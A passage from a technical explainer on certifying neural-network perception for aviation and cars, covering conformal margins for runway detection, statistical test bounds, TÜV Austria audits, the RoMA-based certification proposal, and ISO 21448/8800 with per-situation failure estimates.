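4. Take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest score as the margin, where the brackets mean rounding up.
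5. Draw a circle with this radius around every corner that the network predicts on a new image.

With 999 images and *α* = 0.05, the margin is the 950th score, because 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the new image is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the margin, in which case all four true corners are inside their circles.

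The argument does not require Gaussian errors or any knowledge of how the network works, so it suits a black box. It also holds for a poor network, which gets the same coverage (the share of cases in which the margin contains the true value) with a larger margin.

However, the method needs at least 1/*α* − 1 cases to give a finite margin. For *α* = 0.05 that is 19 images, but for a miss rate of one in 10 million it is 9,999,999. Protection levels can be calculated for such small probabilities with much less data, but only by assuming a particular noise distribution and fault rate. Conformal prediction does not use those assumptions, so it cannot extrapolate beyond the data.

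### Boxes around runways and signals

Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to the first step of a landing system, in which a network draws a box around the runway. The next step looks for the runway's corners inside the box, so the box must contain the whole runway. Ordinary accuracy scores do not measure whether it does. Two standard networks scored about 97% and 98% when a box only had to overlap the runway well, but around 1% on a similar score that also required the box to contain all of it.

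The researchers calculated a separate margin for each side of the box. They allowed 30% of boxes to miss part of the runway and gave each side a quarter of that, 7.5%. This is cautious because one bad box often has errors on several sides. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, against a target of 70%. On average, each side moved outward by 7 to 12 pixels. The score that requires containment rose to between 53% and 57%.

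The guarantee held in this test with little downside, but it is weak. If a system cuts off part of the runway in a quarter of its images, later steps must do a lot to compensate. A stricter target would need larger boxes, and the researchers did not report how much larger.

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal methods to a similar task on railways, drawing boxes around signals seen from the driver's position.

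A margin around a box does not help if the network misses the object entirely. *SCORE* (2026), which uses conformal margins to keep aircraft away from obstacles in enclosed spaces, claims coverage only for surfaces that are in range, in view and not hidden behind something else.

### Coverage on average

The guarantee applies to the average over all cases. Coverage of 95% could mean 99% on the nine approaches in ten that take place in clear weather and only 59% on the one in ten in haze, since 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) reports a similar gap in software that finds described moments in videos. Coverage was 87.9% overall but 75.2% for the group of cases labelled "long".

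Developers can calibrate each group separately, for example with one margin for clear weather and another for haze. In the video study, this recovered part of the lost coverage. However, each group needs its own labelled data, and somebody has to think of the group first. Developers also cannot keep making the groups smaller until the guarantee applies to each individual case. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that such a guarantee is possible only with prediction sets too degenerate to be useful.

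The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the one set a developer has may give lower coverage. With 19 images, the margin is the largest of the 19 scores, and there is a 14% chance that its true coverage is below 90%. With 999 images, the true coverage will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.3%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a guarantee that remains informative with little data.

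### New cases that differ from the old ones

The ranking argument fails if new images are harder than the calibration images. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured the resulting loss of coverage in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. Their task closely resembles the landing problem. A spacecraft has to work out a satellite's pose from a camera image, and nearly all labelled images are synthetic. They calibrated on synthetic images for 90% coverage and tested on laboratory photographs of a satellite model. Coverage was 80.4% in soft light and 66.0% in harsh, direct light.

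Some of these failures came with a warning, because no pose was compatible with all the margins. In 8.0% of the images in soft light and 18.1% of those in harsh light, the method failed without warning, giving a plausible set of poses that did not include the true one. When the target coverage was 70%, actual coverage in harsh light fell to 1.5%.

To fix this, the researchers used another network to make the synthetic calibration images look like the photographs. This left the satellite in the same position, so the labels remained correct. At the 90% target, coverage rose to about 93% in both kinds of light, and silent failures fell to about 3%. But the margins also became much larger. In the examples they show, the typical margin around each point grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

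This result is encouraging, but the test favoured the method because the translating network had already trained on the test photographs, although without their labels. The researchers also show that coverage is at least 1 − *α* − *d*, where *d* measures how much the scores on translated and real images differ. Nobody can calculate *d* without labelled real images, and a developer with enough of them could calibrate on them directly.

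Runway images have the same problem. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on images from five sources, including satellite maps and flight simulators. A detector trained only on the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other four sources. A margin calibrated on one simulator may therefore be far too small for another, let alone for a real camera. Training on all five sources gave the best average results.

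Researchers have proposed several other repairs:

- Developers can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. In the video study, this fully restored coverage when moving between two data sets in one direction and did nothing in the other, where the calibration data lacked the necessary cases. No weighting can make up for a complete absence of snowy runways.
- They can use the network's own outputs as provisional labels for new images. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduced the loss of coverage this way, but with larger prediction sets, and their lower bounds assume that the shift is limited.
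- They can recalibrate during operation. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a method that looks for drift and bases new margins on recent cases. This requires the true answer soon after each prediction. An aircraft with such an accurate second source of position would hardly need the camera, and recalibrating after the flight is too late for the approach on which conditions changed.

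### Successive frames

A camera that takes 30 images a second collects 999 images in about 33 seconds, but they all come from one approach, so they amount to far fewer than 999 separate cases.

Dependence also changes what the guarantee means for a landing. With 95% coverage per image, an approach of 1,000 images has 50 misses on average. A filter can remove most of them if they are scattered. If they are concentrated, the margin may fail throughout one approach in 20 and hold on all the others. The second case is much more dangerous, even though coverage per image is the same in both.

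One solution is to treat a whole approach as one case and use its largest error as the score. With the chosen probability, the margin then holds for every image of a new approach. The margin will be larger because it has to cover the worst moment of each approach, and the developer will need many separate approaches. If those share runways, it is safer to treat each runway as one case. LARD 2.0 lists close to 980 runways, with about half of the airports reserved for training. If the remaining 490 or so runways each supplied one case, the smallest miss rate for which conformal prediction could give a finite margin would be about one in 500.

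## Certification by statistical test: TÜV Austria and a 2026 proposal

A certifier can measure how often the finished network fails on a random sample of the cases it will face, instead of attaching an uncertainty to each output. This test requires no access to the network's weights. The certification body TÜV Austria audits AI systems largely on this basis, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes that regulators require a related test.

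### What a clean run of tests proves

The 3/*n* rule mentioned earlier, in connection with EASA's generalisation bounds, has a short derivation. Suppose a network fails on a share *p* of all cases, and a tester draws *n* of them independently and at random. Each case passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

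(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

A network with a failure rate above 3 divided by the number of tests would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion, the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, takes about 3 billion. For 99% confidence, these numbers rise to about 4,600 and 4.6 billion.

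With one failure, the tester adds the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none. The sum is about e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is 4.74. The same method gives the other rows.

| Failures observed | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Tests needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 / *n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 / *n* | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 / *n* | 6,300 |
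| 5 | 10.51 / *n* | 10,510 |

One failure in 3,000 tests thus raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. The tester has to fix the number of tests and the number of permitted failures beforehand. If the tester responded to one failure by extending the run to 4,740 tests and accepting the network if it didn't fail again, a network with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass at one stage or the other about 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%. If the developer repairs the fault, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier tests were of a different network.

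The test can also reject networks that meet the requirement. A network that fails once in 3,000 cases, three times better than required, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a network would have to fail only about once in 58,000 cases.

### TÜV Austria's method

TÜV Austria started work on AI auditing in 2019 with the machine-learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and published its first audit catalogue in 2021. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the second edition. Its core is three demands on the developer:

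- a statistical definition of the application domain
- minimum performance requirements, derived from a risk analysis
- a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain

The definition of the domain goes further than EASA's operational design domain. Besides the intended use and the technical requirements for inputs, such as camera settings, it includes a procedure for drawing samples, without which an accuracy figure has no clear meaning.

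Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system could reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If half the sample is red, a system with 80% accuracy must get at least 60% of the red parts right. The same choice arises in testing a runway finder, since a random sample of approaches may include very few with snow. A developer who cares about snow has to sample those approaches separately and set a minimum for them.

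The weak point is the definition, because it is a text that people can interpret differently. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this and borrow a legal idea, the "average informed user", to settle what the definition covers. Two competent auditors could still disagree about whether a half-cleared runway belongs in the domain, and statistical testing cannot resolve that disagreement.

In their example of the test, the required accuracy is 90%. A system that classifies 94 of 100 samples correctly does not pass, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. A system that classifies 188 of 200 correctly, which is also 94%, does pass, because the corresponding figure is 3.2%. Two hundred samples are enough here only because the requirement allows one error in ten.

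Developers usually have several requirements to meet, and Schweighofer and colleagues want the 5% risk of error to cover all the tests together. One correction divides that risk among the tests, so ten tests would each run at 0.5%. This is stricter than necessary when a certificate depends on passing every test. Even if each test ran at 5%, a system that falls short on one requirement would have to pass that test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other tests there are. The correction matters much more when a developer can try again after failing.

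### Lessons from the audits

The functional part of the catalogue has 13 sections, which cover a system from the definition of its task to its documentation. Other parts cover software security, ethics and data protection. For each functional section, Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from their audits, but they do not say how common these were.

Many of these mistakes would invalidate the statistical test. Some developers trained and tested on data from German-speaking countries for a product they meant to sell across Europe. Others simulated difficult operating conditions with image filters, so neither the training data nor the test data included real examples of those conditions. Some test sets were too small to support a conclusion.

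The most insidious problem is data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Auditors found frames of one video in both the training and the test data. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a pneumonia-detection network whose developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and test sets. The same patients appeared in both sets, so the network could recognise the patient instead of the disease. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, performance fell. The 3/*n* bound assumes independent cases, so this kind of leakage makes it far too low.

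Two other findings were that developers had not tested their input checks separately from the model and had not logged when the fallback took over. A certifier would need both the test results and the logs to estimate how many errors a monitor catches.

The auditors use explanations only to look for faults, such as the reliance on snow in the wolf example. Schweighofer and colleagues criticise developers who show users an explanation as a sign that an output is trustworthy, when they should show an uncertainty estimate instead.

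### What the certificate covers

According to *Solution*, TÜV AUSTRIA's web page for the scheme, auditors check the catalogue of requirements, examine documents, interview staff and inspect the model before TÜV Austria issues a certificate. They return every year for a monitoring audit, and the product must be recertified after three years. The scheme covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples.

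TÜV Austria reports several audits of AI systems already in production. Neither the white paper nor the web page names a certificate holder, so outsiders cannot compare a certified failure rate with a product's later record. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the certificate as a statement that a system meets the catalogue's requirements. The scheme is not accredited, and they say it does not count as the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires, though they expect the approach to satisfy the European standards now in preparation.

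Retraining creates a problem that most conventional products don't have, because a test result applies only to the weights that the auditors tested. An updated model needs a new test, and each new test gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5% per test, a developer who submits 20 inadequate versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose spreading the risk over the sequence of versions. Suppose a developer plans five versions and assigns 1% to each. If the first passes, its 1% carries over and the second gets 2%. If the second fails, that 2% is lost and the third starts again at 1%. A developer with a good record therefore faces easier tests. However, the first test must be larger, because showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 at the 1% level takes about 4,600 cases without a failure.

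### An authority sets the limit

TÜV Austria leaves part of the decision about acceptable risk to the developer. For example, the confidence required of a test depends on how much residual risk the developer will accept. Levy and Perl want a public authority to make this decision instead. In the first stage of their proposal, the authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and the domain of input variations, *ε*, within which the system must behave consistently. In the second stage, a statistical test is used to check whether the system's failure rate is below *δ*.

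Levy and Perl argue that laws such as the AI Act require acceptable risk without giving a number for it. Engineers cannot derive that number from the system, because it depends on what harm a society will accept in return for the benefit. Levy and Perl compare it with a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents for the sake of mobility. Publishing *δ* beforehand would let others challenge the choice, and anybody with access to the product could repeat the test. This is the strongest part of the proposal and would be useful with almost any sound test.

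### How the proposed test works

Levy and Perl rely on two existing tools. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced a way to estimate how likely a random disturbance is to make a network misclassify a given input. It has four steps:

1. Create many random variations of the input, none of them larger than *ε*.
2. Run the network on each variation and record the highest confidence it assigns to any wrong answer.
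3. Check whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, and try to transform them mathematically if they do not.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's confidence will exceed a set threshold.

The fourth step lets RoMA estimate very small probabilities from few tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 variations give wrong answers an average confidence of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the normal curve gives a probability of about one in a billion of crossing it. Since no variation came near the threshold, this estimate comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, which 1,000 values cannot confirm so far from the average. If one variation in 100,000 triggered a completely different response, a sample of 1,000 would miss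 it 99% of the time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

The second tool extends the result from one input to a whole category, such as images containing a pedestrian. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) draw random inputs from the category, apply RoMA to each one that the network classifies correctly, and average the results. They found that robustness differed significantly between categories, which an overall average would have hidden.

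Restricting the calculation to correctly classified inputs leaves a gap in the proposed certificate. If *m* is the share of original inputs that the network gets wrong and *r* is the average probability that a variation upsets a correct answer, then

failure rate on varied inputs ≈ *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*,

assuming that the network also gets variations of the misclassified inputs wrong. A network that misses 1% of pedestrians outright and is almost perfectly stable on the rest fails about 1% of the time, but gRoMA would report only the tiny value of *r*. Levy and Perl describe the result as an upper bound on the true failure rate, which it is not unless somebody also measures *m*. An ordinary test on fresh images would do that.

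The average also has a sampling error, which gRoMA bounds with Hoeffding's inequality. For *n* independent inputs, the chance that the average understates the true value by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*nt*²). Because *t* is squared, small margins require very large samples. A margin of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million inputs, 500 times as many as the clean-run test. Levy and Perl mention certifying a rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence and note that the inequality gives the required sample size in advance. They do not state that size, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, or some 73,000 years of testing at a million inputs a second. They concede that the inequality is very conservative, but even the clean-run test would require 4.6 billion inputs.

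### The experiments and their numbers

The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from an earlier paper, *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), in which Levy, Ashrov and Katz compared its estimates with those of Exact Count. Exact Count divides the space of inputs into ever smaller regions until it can calculate the exact share that causes errors. The two methods agreed to within 1% on the networks for which Exact Count finished within 24 hours. According to Levy and Perl, these networks were small, such as the 300-neuron ones used in research on aircraft collision avoidance, and RoMA took less than 16 minutes.

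Another comparison used language models and random typing errors. The confidences often failed the check for a normal distribution, which removes the formal guarantee, but the estimates were still close. RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. That is good accuracy for a network that fails on about 6% of variations. However, the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit, so these experiments cannot show that RoMA is reliable at that level.

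Levy and Perl's main example is a camera system that brakes a car automatically when it detects a pedestrian. They set *δ* at one in a billion per hour and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. To calculate the total risk, they multiply how often each disturbance occurs by the probability of failure when it does, then add the three results. If glare were present 1% of the time and were allotted half of *δ*, the failure rate in glare could be up to 50 in a billion per hour. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but the calculated total omits any disturbance that nobody listed. The example has no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

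The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, inputs outside the stated domain, fairness or explainability, and it lapses if conditions change materially. When the confidences do not follow a normal distribution, the suggested alternatives are exhaustive calculation, which is impractical for large networks, or a narrower domain in which the distribution is normal. But if developers can redraw the domain after looking at the results, the certificate may leave out conditions in which the car has to brake because the statistical method does not work there.

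### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

The difficulty is much older than neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a program would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

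They also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to find and fix errors, record how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In data from a real program, the extrapolated failure rate reached the required level after 23 errors were removed, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. No feasible test can establish that the versions fail independently, which is also the problem with using two AI perception systems to check each other. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occur once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program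 processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. That is more than 400 million test cases, and for a learned model the obstacle would then be data, because each case needs a correct answer to compare with the output.

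Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose a tester initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

Ten thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance that the next 10,000 will also be failure-free. Being 99% sure of the next 10,000 would take 990,000 failure-free hours. Littlewood likewise argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability have scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety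 level but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### What prior evidence can add

Some evidence about a product usually exists before its final test, and Bayesian statistics can take it into account. The simplest way is to express that evidence as an equivalent number of failure-free tests. Suppose a network that finds runways has passed 20,000 simulated approaches without a failure, and the certifier judges that each counts as a tenth of a real one. The simulation then counts as 2,000 tests, and the developer needs only about 1,000 real ones to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. The result depends on the weight the certifier chooses, and simulated runs may count for almost nothing if the simulator omits the condition that makes the network fail.

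Engineers can save more if they have good reason to believe that a program contains no relevant fault at all. Suppose they are 90% sure of this, and assume the worst otherwise, a failure rate only just above the limit of one in 1,000. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the program is faulty is

0.1 × e^(−*n*/1,000) / (0.1 × e^(−*n*/1,000) + 0.9).

This falls to 5% after about 750 tests, a quarter of the usual number. Fewer tests are needed because the engineers' 90% confidence is that the system is perfect. If they were only 90% sure that the failure rate was within the limit, the rate might be so close to the limit that tests without failures could hardly distinguish an acceptable system from an unacceptable one.

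At one in a billion, even this belief helps the tester little. Three million clean tests would reduce the probability of a fault only from 10% to 9.97%, so nearly all the confidence would still come from the prior.

It can be reasonable to believe that a short program is perfect if engineers have verified it against its specification, as with a rule that brakes a taxiing aircraft. Hardly anyone would believe this of a network that finds runways in photographs, because such a network usually has a known and considerable error rate. Prior evidence can reduce the number of tests needed to show that the network is modestly reliable, but it cannot make up for the testing that the highest levels of reliability would require.

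### Can past samples vouch for future behaviour?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) rejects certification by test more fundamentally. Perl, who co-wrote it, proposed such a certificate with Levy a year later. The paper argues that a safety test needs a causal theory connecting its result to untested cases. Physics provides one for cars, so a car that protects its occupants in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. A deep network can use any correlation in its data, and people do not know which ones it has used, so its past results give no assurance about new inputs.

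Their example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In a small set of test questions, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". A model that refuses only requests containing that word gets a perfect score, but then gives bomb-making instructions to a child who asks for them without using the word.

The example is a good argument against hand-picked questions, but a weaker one against random sampling. The 3/*n* bound requires no theory of how a network works, just as an opinion poll requires no theory of how each voter decides. If testers draw requests at random from those that children actually make, a model relying on "help" will fail as often in the test as in use, apart from chance. Dangerous requests may be so rare that a general sample contains none, so testers should sample them separately, as with the red parts. The result puts an upper limit on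 the toy's failure rate, but it cannot identify the next request that will cause a failure.

Stanovsky and colleagues also object that developers modify their models until they pass a benchmark. TÜV Austria's rules address this by withholding the test data from developers and making the test stricter for repeated attempts.

The harder part of their objection is that the domain can change after the test. A test result is valid only for the domain as it was on the day, just as a poll is valid only for the population sampled. TÜV Austria and Levy and Perl both reply, in much the same way, that the certificate applies to a fixed domain and that someone monitors whether the system is still inside it. Schweighofer and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the correct answers stay the same and only the mix of inputs changes, a model's error rate can rise by no more than *d*, the distance between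 the old and new input distributions, measured as the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs.

That protects an ordinary accuracy requirement well. If *d* is 0.01, a system with 94% accuracy still has at least 93%. It is much weaker protection for a low failure rate. Suppose a runway finder fails once in 1,000 approaches, and a new type of lighting appears on 1% of approaches, where the network fails half the time. The failure rate becomes

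0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006,

six times the certified figure, although 99% of approaches have not changed. A monitor would have to notice a shift of one percentage point in a stream of complicated images, and Schweighofer and colleagues warn that the usual statistical tests lose much of their power on data of that kind.

Any guarantee that covers every case also needs some theory. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods for extending a guarantee from samples to all states typically need prior knowledge, such as a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states. Without such knowledge, the paper's method guarantees only that, from most states, the system will probably stay safe for one more step. Small risks add up over many steps. If each of 1,000 independent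 steps carries a 0.1% risk of leaving the safe region, the chance of leaving it at some point is 63%.

A fixed and monitored domain thus answers the objection for moderate failure rates in stable conditions. Physics gives a crash-test engineer reason to expect good results in conditions outside the test, but a fixed and monitored domain gives a certifier no such reason. Deliberate attacks are the extreme case because an attacker chooses the inputs, so no past sample represents them. Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their certificate. TÜV Austria requires developers to try current attack methods on the model, which can expose weaknesses but cannot provide an estimate of how often an attacker will succeed.

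## Estimating perception failures in road vehicles

A neural network can fail far more often in some conditions than it does on average across its whole domain. This is a particular problem for cars, because a camera-based pedestrian detector has to work in sun, rain, fog and darkness, and the conditions it handles worst may be rare in tests. Vehicle safety researchers have therefore tried to estimate failures separately for each driving situation and to show how much evidence supports each estimate.

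### Harm without a fault

A car's emergency brake may fail to react to a pedestrian in fog even though the camera and computer work and the code does what its programmers intended. ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with harm caused by faults. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers cases like this one, where nothing is faulty. It deals with "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or performance too poor for the situation. It applies to everything from simple driver assistance to full automation, and includes foreseeable misuse but not cyberattacks.

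The standard's goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, so it accepts that some risk will remain. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes how developers are meant to meet this goal. They look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, that expose a weakness in the system. They then change the design or restrict where the car may operate, and repeat the search. Finally, they must argue that any triggering conditions they haven't found are unlikely enough.

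That last step is the hardest, and Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for it. They cite the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448, so their criticism may not fully apply to the 2022 text.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends the approach to AI. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. It describes the properties of an AI system that a developer can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the developer of a pedestrian detector still has to choose how to estimate its failures.

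ISO writes standards but does not certify products. In the European Union, an authority decides whether a type of vehicle may be sold. According to Burton and McDermid, a 2022 regulation bases this decision for fully automated vehicles on a fixed set of scenarios and tests, an assessment of the safety concept, a credibility check of the simulation tools, and reports on vehicles in service. A regulator could also require an independent assessment against the ISO standards for approval. Even without that requirement, manufacturers have a reason to comply with the standards, which can serve as the minimum for good practice when someone decides who is liable for an accident.

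Both documents are in use, and ISO has marked both for revision. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and ISO plans to turn the AI specification into a series with separate parts for vocabulary and general requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists two related technical reports that began in June 2026, on subjects that developers now have to work out for themselves: *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

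### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, start from the complaint that developers often report a performance figure without making clear how much confidence it deserves. They use Subjective Logic, a form of probability theory that keeps missing evidence separate from unfavourable evidence. If a component succeeds *r* times and fails *s* times in a test, the result becomes three numbers that add up to 1:

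belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 acts like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and it matters less as real data accumulate. With no data, belief and disbelief are zero and uncertainty is 1.

Take two pedestrian detectors that both miss 2% of people in their tests. (The figures are invented.)

| | Detector A | Detector B |
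| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the test | 50 | 10,000 |
| People missed | 1 | 200 |
| Belief | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| Disbelief | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Uncertainty | 0.038 | 0.0002 |
| 95% range for the true miss rate | 0.5% to 10% | 1.7% to 2.3% |

If the requirement is a miss rate below 3%, detector B meets it comfortably, while detector A might miss three times as many people as allowed, a difference that the 2% figure alone does not show.

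An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all miss rates as equally likely gives the same ranges, so the three numbers contain no new statistics, but Subjective Logic adds rules for combining them. Those rules matter because uncertainty as defined here depends only on the number of cases, so ten thousand photographs of one sunny street would also give an uncertainty of 0.0002.

A companion paper, *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024), uses one of these rules to let doubts about the data weaken a result. It multiplies the belief and disbelief in the result by the belief in a supporting claim, for example that the test data cover the intended conditions, and adds the amount removed to the uncertainty. Poor data therefore make a result less informative without counting as evidence that the component fails.

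They tried this on a network that recognises German traffic signs. It found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall (the share of real cases detected) of 98%. Allowing for sample size gave a range of 95.6% to 99.1%. When they also allowed for imperfect calibration, the lower end fell to 94%, and they recommend using at most this figure in a safety argument. If the data covered only 90% of the listed combinations of conditions, the lower end would be 70%.

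These corrections go in a sensible direction, but the exact figures are less reliable. The paper calls the ranges 95% intervals, but its formulas produce 99% intervals. The discount for calibration is also hard to justify, because missed signs are counted by comparing the network's answers with the labels, and badly calibrated confidences do not change that count. Herd and Burton acknowledge that somebody still has to test whether the combined figures reflect the real statistical uncertainty.

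### Why one average misleads

CUBICS, which Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, applies the same three numbers to each driving situation. In their main experiment, they trained a standard object detector, YOLOv12, on street photographs from the public BDD100K collection and tested it on the collection's 10,000 validation images. The table gives their results for detecting people. The ranges in the last column come from applying the Bayesian calculation above to the counts.

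| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated recall | Uncertainty | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 | 64.7% to 65.9% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 | 63.6% to 66.4% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 | 53% to 63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.0833 | 10% to 44% |

A problem in fog does not show up in the overall figure. Only 22 people in the test, fewer than one in a thousand, appear in fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector had missed all of them, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. A car used in a foggy valley could encounter such conditions far more often than the photographers did.

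In Herd and colleagues' results, even the upper end of the range for recall in the foggy dawn is well below the recall in clear daylight. This contradicts their decision to list the foggy dawn among the situations where recall "appears adequate" but more testing is needed. It would be sensible to improve the detector or keep the car off the road in such fog, and also to collect more data. Several of the 22 people may appear in the same photograph, which would make the evidence weaker than 22 independent observations.

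These figures are not accident rates, because a detector that misses a distant, half-hidden person in one photograph may find that person a second later. The experiment also counts that miss the same as missing someone directly in front of the car.

### How CUBICS builds its estimates

Engineers first choose the properties of the surroundings that are likely to affect the component, such as rain, wind and time of day. If each of these three properties has two values, there are eight possible situations. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, and it counts successes and failures separately for each one. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall estimate for the component.

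The counts can come from cars on the road, where the component can run in "shadow mode", like the shadow operations that EASA would allow, so that its errors harm nobody. BDD100K came with labels marking the people in each photograph, but a car in traffic would need another sensor, or somebody to review the recordings, to find a pedestrian that its detector had missed.

The car's situation may be uncertain, so CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of rain is 80% and the detector misses a person, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry count.

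In a first test, the researchers simulated 5,000 observations in eight situations, using failure rates they had set. The estimates approached the true rates in all eight, with narrow ranges for common situations and wider ranges for rare ones. This confirms that the calculation works, but the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions exactly and always gave the method the correct situation.

### Scarce data and wrong labels

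The estimated recall is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. That share is the recall engineers would assume without any data. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the estimate from 64.99% to 65.03% for clear days and from 21.7% to 28.3% for foggy dawns.

With even less data, the assumption matters more. The test set had one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A plain calculation would give a recall of zero. CUBICS gives 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. The high uncertainty is appropriate, but the 33% is nearly meaningless, because changing the assumed share from 0.1 to 0.9 would move it from 7% to 60%. An engineer who copied the estimate into a safety case without the uncertainty would be using a number that came almost entirely from an assumption.

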